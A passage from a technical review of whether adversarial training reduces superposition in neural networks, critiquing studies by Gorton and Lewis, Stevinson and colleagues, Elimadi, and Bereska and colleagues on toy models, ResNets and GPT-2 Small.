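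They measure superposition as features per dimension, the sum of all squared weights divided by 20. In this network, that is also the average factor by which WᵀW amplifies a perturbation over the 20 independent directions that pass through the hidden layer. The factor is 1 for 20 perpendicular features of length 1, and 5 for 100 features of length 1 spread evenly. So when adversarial training lowers this measure, by definition it also lowers the network's average slope before the ReLU. The experiment shows that the network became smoother in this sense, but not that storing fewer features was the cause. Multiplying every weight by 0.71 would halve the interference without changing the arrangement of the features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, likewise object that rescaling the weights can change this measure arbitrarily.

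*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of this problem by using a classification task in which each input contains evidence for several classes and the correct label is the class with the most. When the hidden layer had fewer dimensions than there were classes, PGD perturbations closely matched the direction predicted from the overlaps, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. When there was one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts at each perturbation budget produced no adversarial examples. The evidence for each class was the same in both cases, so the same feature can be robust or fragile depending on how the network stores it. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and they leave the effect of adversarial training to future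 work.

### Dropping seventy features

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that Gorton and Lewis got their result because adversarial training drops the non-robust features, which leaves fewer to store. To test this, Elimadi used the same network but gave 30 features an amplitude of 6.0 and the other 70 an amplitude of 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 low-amplitude features at all four sparsity levels tested. At the two highest levels, the ordinary network dropped none.

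Given the choice of amplitudes, the match is much less surprising than it first appears. The table gives approximate values, calculated from the published method for generating the data, at the highest sparsity level, where each feature is absent 90% of the time.

| | Strong features | Weak features |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 30 | 70 |
| Typical value when present | 5.7 | 0.19 |
| Average number present | 3 | 7 |
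| Share of the total variance | 99.74% | 0.26% |
| Perturbation length that erases those present | 9.9 | 0.5 |

Elimadi set the attack length to about 0.93, which is 10% of the average input length. The strong features determine nearly all of the input length. The attacker can therefore erase every weak feature in a typical input without using the full attack length, but can remove only about a sixth of one strong feature.

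Dropping the weak features also adds little to the error in the reconstruction task. Squared error weights each feature by the square of its amplitude, so a strong feature counts 900 times as much as a weak one. In classification, by contrast, a faint pattern can predict the label as well as a strong one, so dropping it may reduce accuracy. Elimadi acknowledges that the reconstruction task only approximates classification and that results can depend on the ratio of amplitudes.

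A plain smoothness penalty should remove the same features as adversarial training. Suppose training minimises the reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of squared weights, with no attacker. If we ignore overlaps between features, the network drops a feature once λ exceeds twice that feature's variance. This threshold is about 0.0065 for the weak features and 5.9 for the strong ones, so almost any λ between those values would remove the same 70 features. The result therefore doesn't show that adversarial training picks out non-robust features through anything other than its pressure to reduce sensitivity.

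The four sparsity levels run only from 0.78 to 0.90. Elimadi chose this range because, in an earlier experiment where all the features had the same amplitude, the adversarially trained network consistently dropped more features than the ordinary one within it. Both networks dropped most features when features were more common, and kept them all when features were very rare. The consistency in that earlier experiment is therefore partly a result of choosing the range where it appeared. The features in that experiment were statistically identical, so none was less robust than the others before training, yet adversarial training still dropped some. This suggests that the network drops features because doing so reduces interference, and that deliberately making some features less robust affects which ones it drops.

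The paper reports the sum of squared weights but not a Lipschitz constant. The sum fell with adversarial training, and dividing it by 20 gives the average slope before the ReLU. A network with no weight on an input isn't sensitive to that input, so dropping the weak features and becoming smoother are the same change here.

The three accounts disagree largely because they build different features into their data. Li and Li give each class a weak feature that predicts the label and a strong one that the network can use instead. Allen-Zhu and Li include only strong patterns, so the fragile part of what the network learns has to come from training. Elimadi includes weak features, but they are almost no use to the network. Real photographs may well contain all three situations. None of these studies compared adversarial training with a plain penalty on slope, which would show whether smoothing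 alone makes the network select the same features.

### Counting features inside trained networks

Researchers can't list the true features of a trained network, but they can estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They treat each direction as a feature.

Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on 18-layer ResNets trained on ImageNet with different strengths of adversarial training. Using the same number of directions per input, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can't think of another explanation. But a network that no longer responds to fine detail may have simpler activations, which are easier to reconstruct even if the remaining features overlap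 as much as before. Gorton and Lewis also found that PGD raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as we'd expect if attacks activate many overlapping features at once.

Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce the number of features. They calculate each feature's share p of the total activation and define the effective number of features as

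F = exp(−Σ p·log p)

In small image networks, adversarial training increased the number of features by up to 100% when there were two classes and reduced it by up to 60% when there were ten. Single-layer networks lost features if they had few units and gained them if they were wide. In an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost features and the deeper ones gained many. These results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that adversarial training removes features, though the ResNet's early layers might discard fragile patterns while its deeper layers build more features from what remains.

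The measure, F, depends on how evenly a network uses its features as well as on how many it has. If 100 features have equal shares, F is 100. If one feature has half the total and the other 99 split the rest equally, F falls to about 20, although no feature has disappeared. Some of the reported gains and losses could therefore be changes in the balance between features rather than their number.

The closest comparison of otherwise matched networks is in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), in which Elimadi continued training two copies of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on the same text. One copy also trained on attacks that perturb the numbers representing each word. The study then measured a form of sensitivity, the increase in loss under attack, which was 0.362 for that copy and 1.642 for the ordinary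 one.

Both copies were still over 99% accurate at identifying which of two people a sentence referred to. On this task, 1,196 autoencoder features were active in the robust copy, 26% fewer than the 1,612 in the ordinary one. The autoencoder's reconstruction error was also 2.65% lower for the robust copy. Both measures generally fell further as training produced more robust models.

Elimadi also looked for the smallest set of internal connections that could reproduce each copy's behaviour on the task. To reproduce 95% of it, the robust copy needed 2,000 connections and the ordinary one 16,000. But to reproduce 70%, the robust copy needed 1,000 and the ordinary one 512. Having fewer active features therefore doesn't always mean that fewer connections can reproduce most of a network's behaviour.

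The lower feature count fits the removal account, but a less sensitive network could also produce it by giving similar sentences more similar activations. The same features would then keep recurring, and fewer different ones would appear over the whole test. Robustness also lowered the model's score on a second task, completing a range of years with a later year, from 0.671 to 0.442, so some of the features that disappeared there may have been useful.
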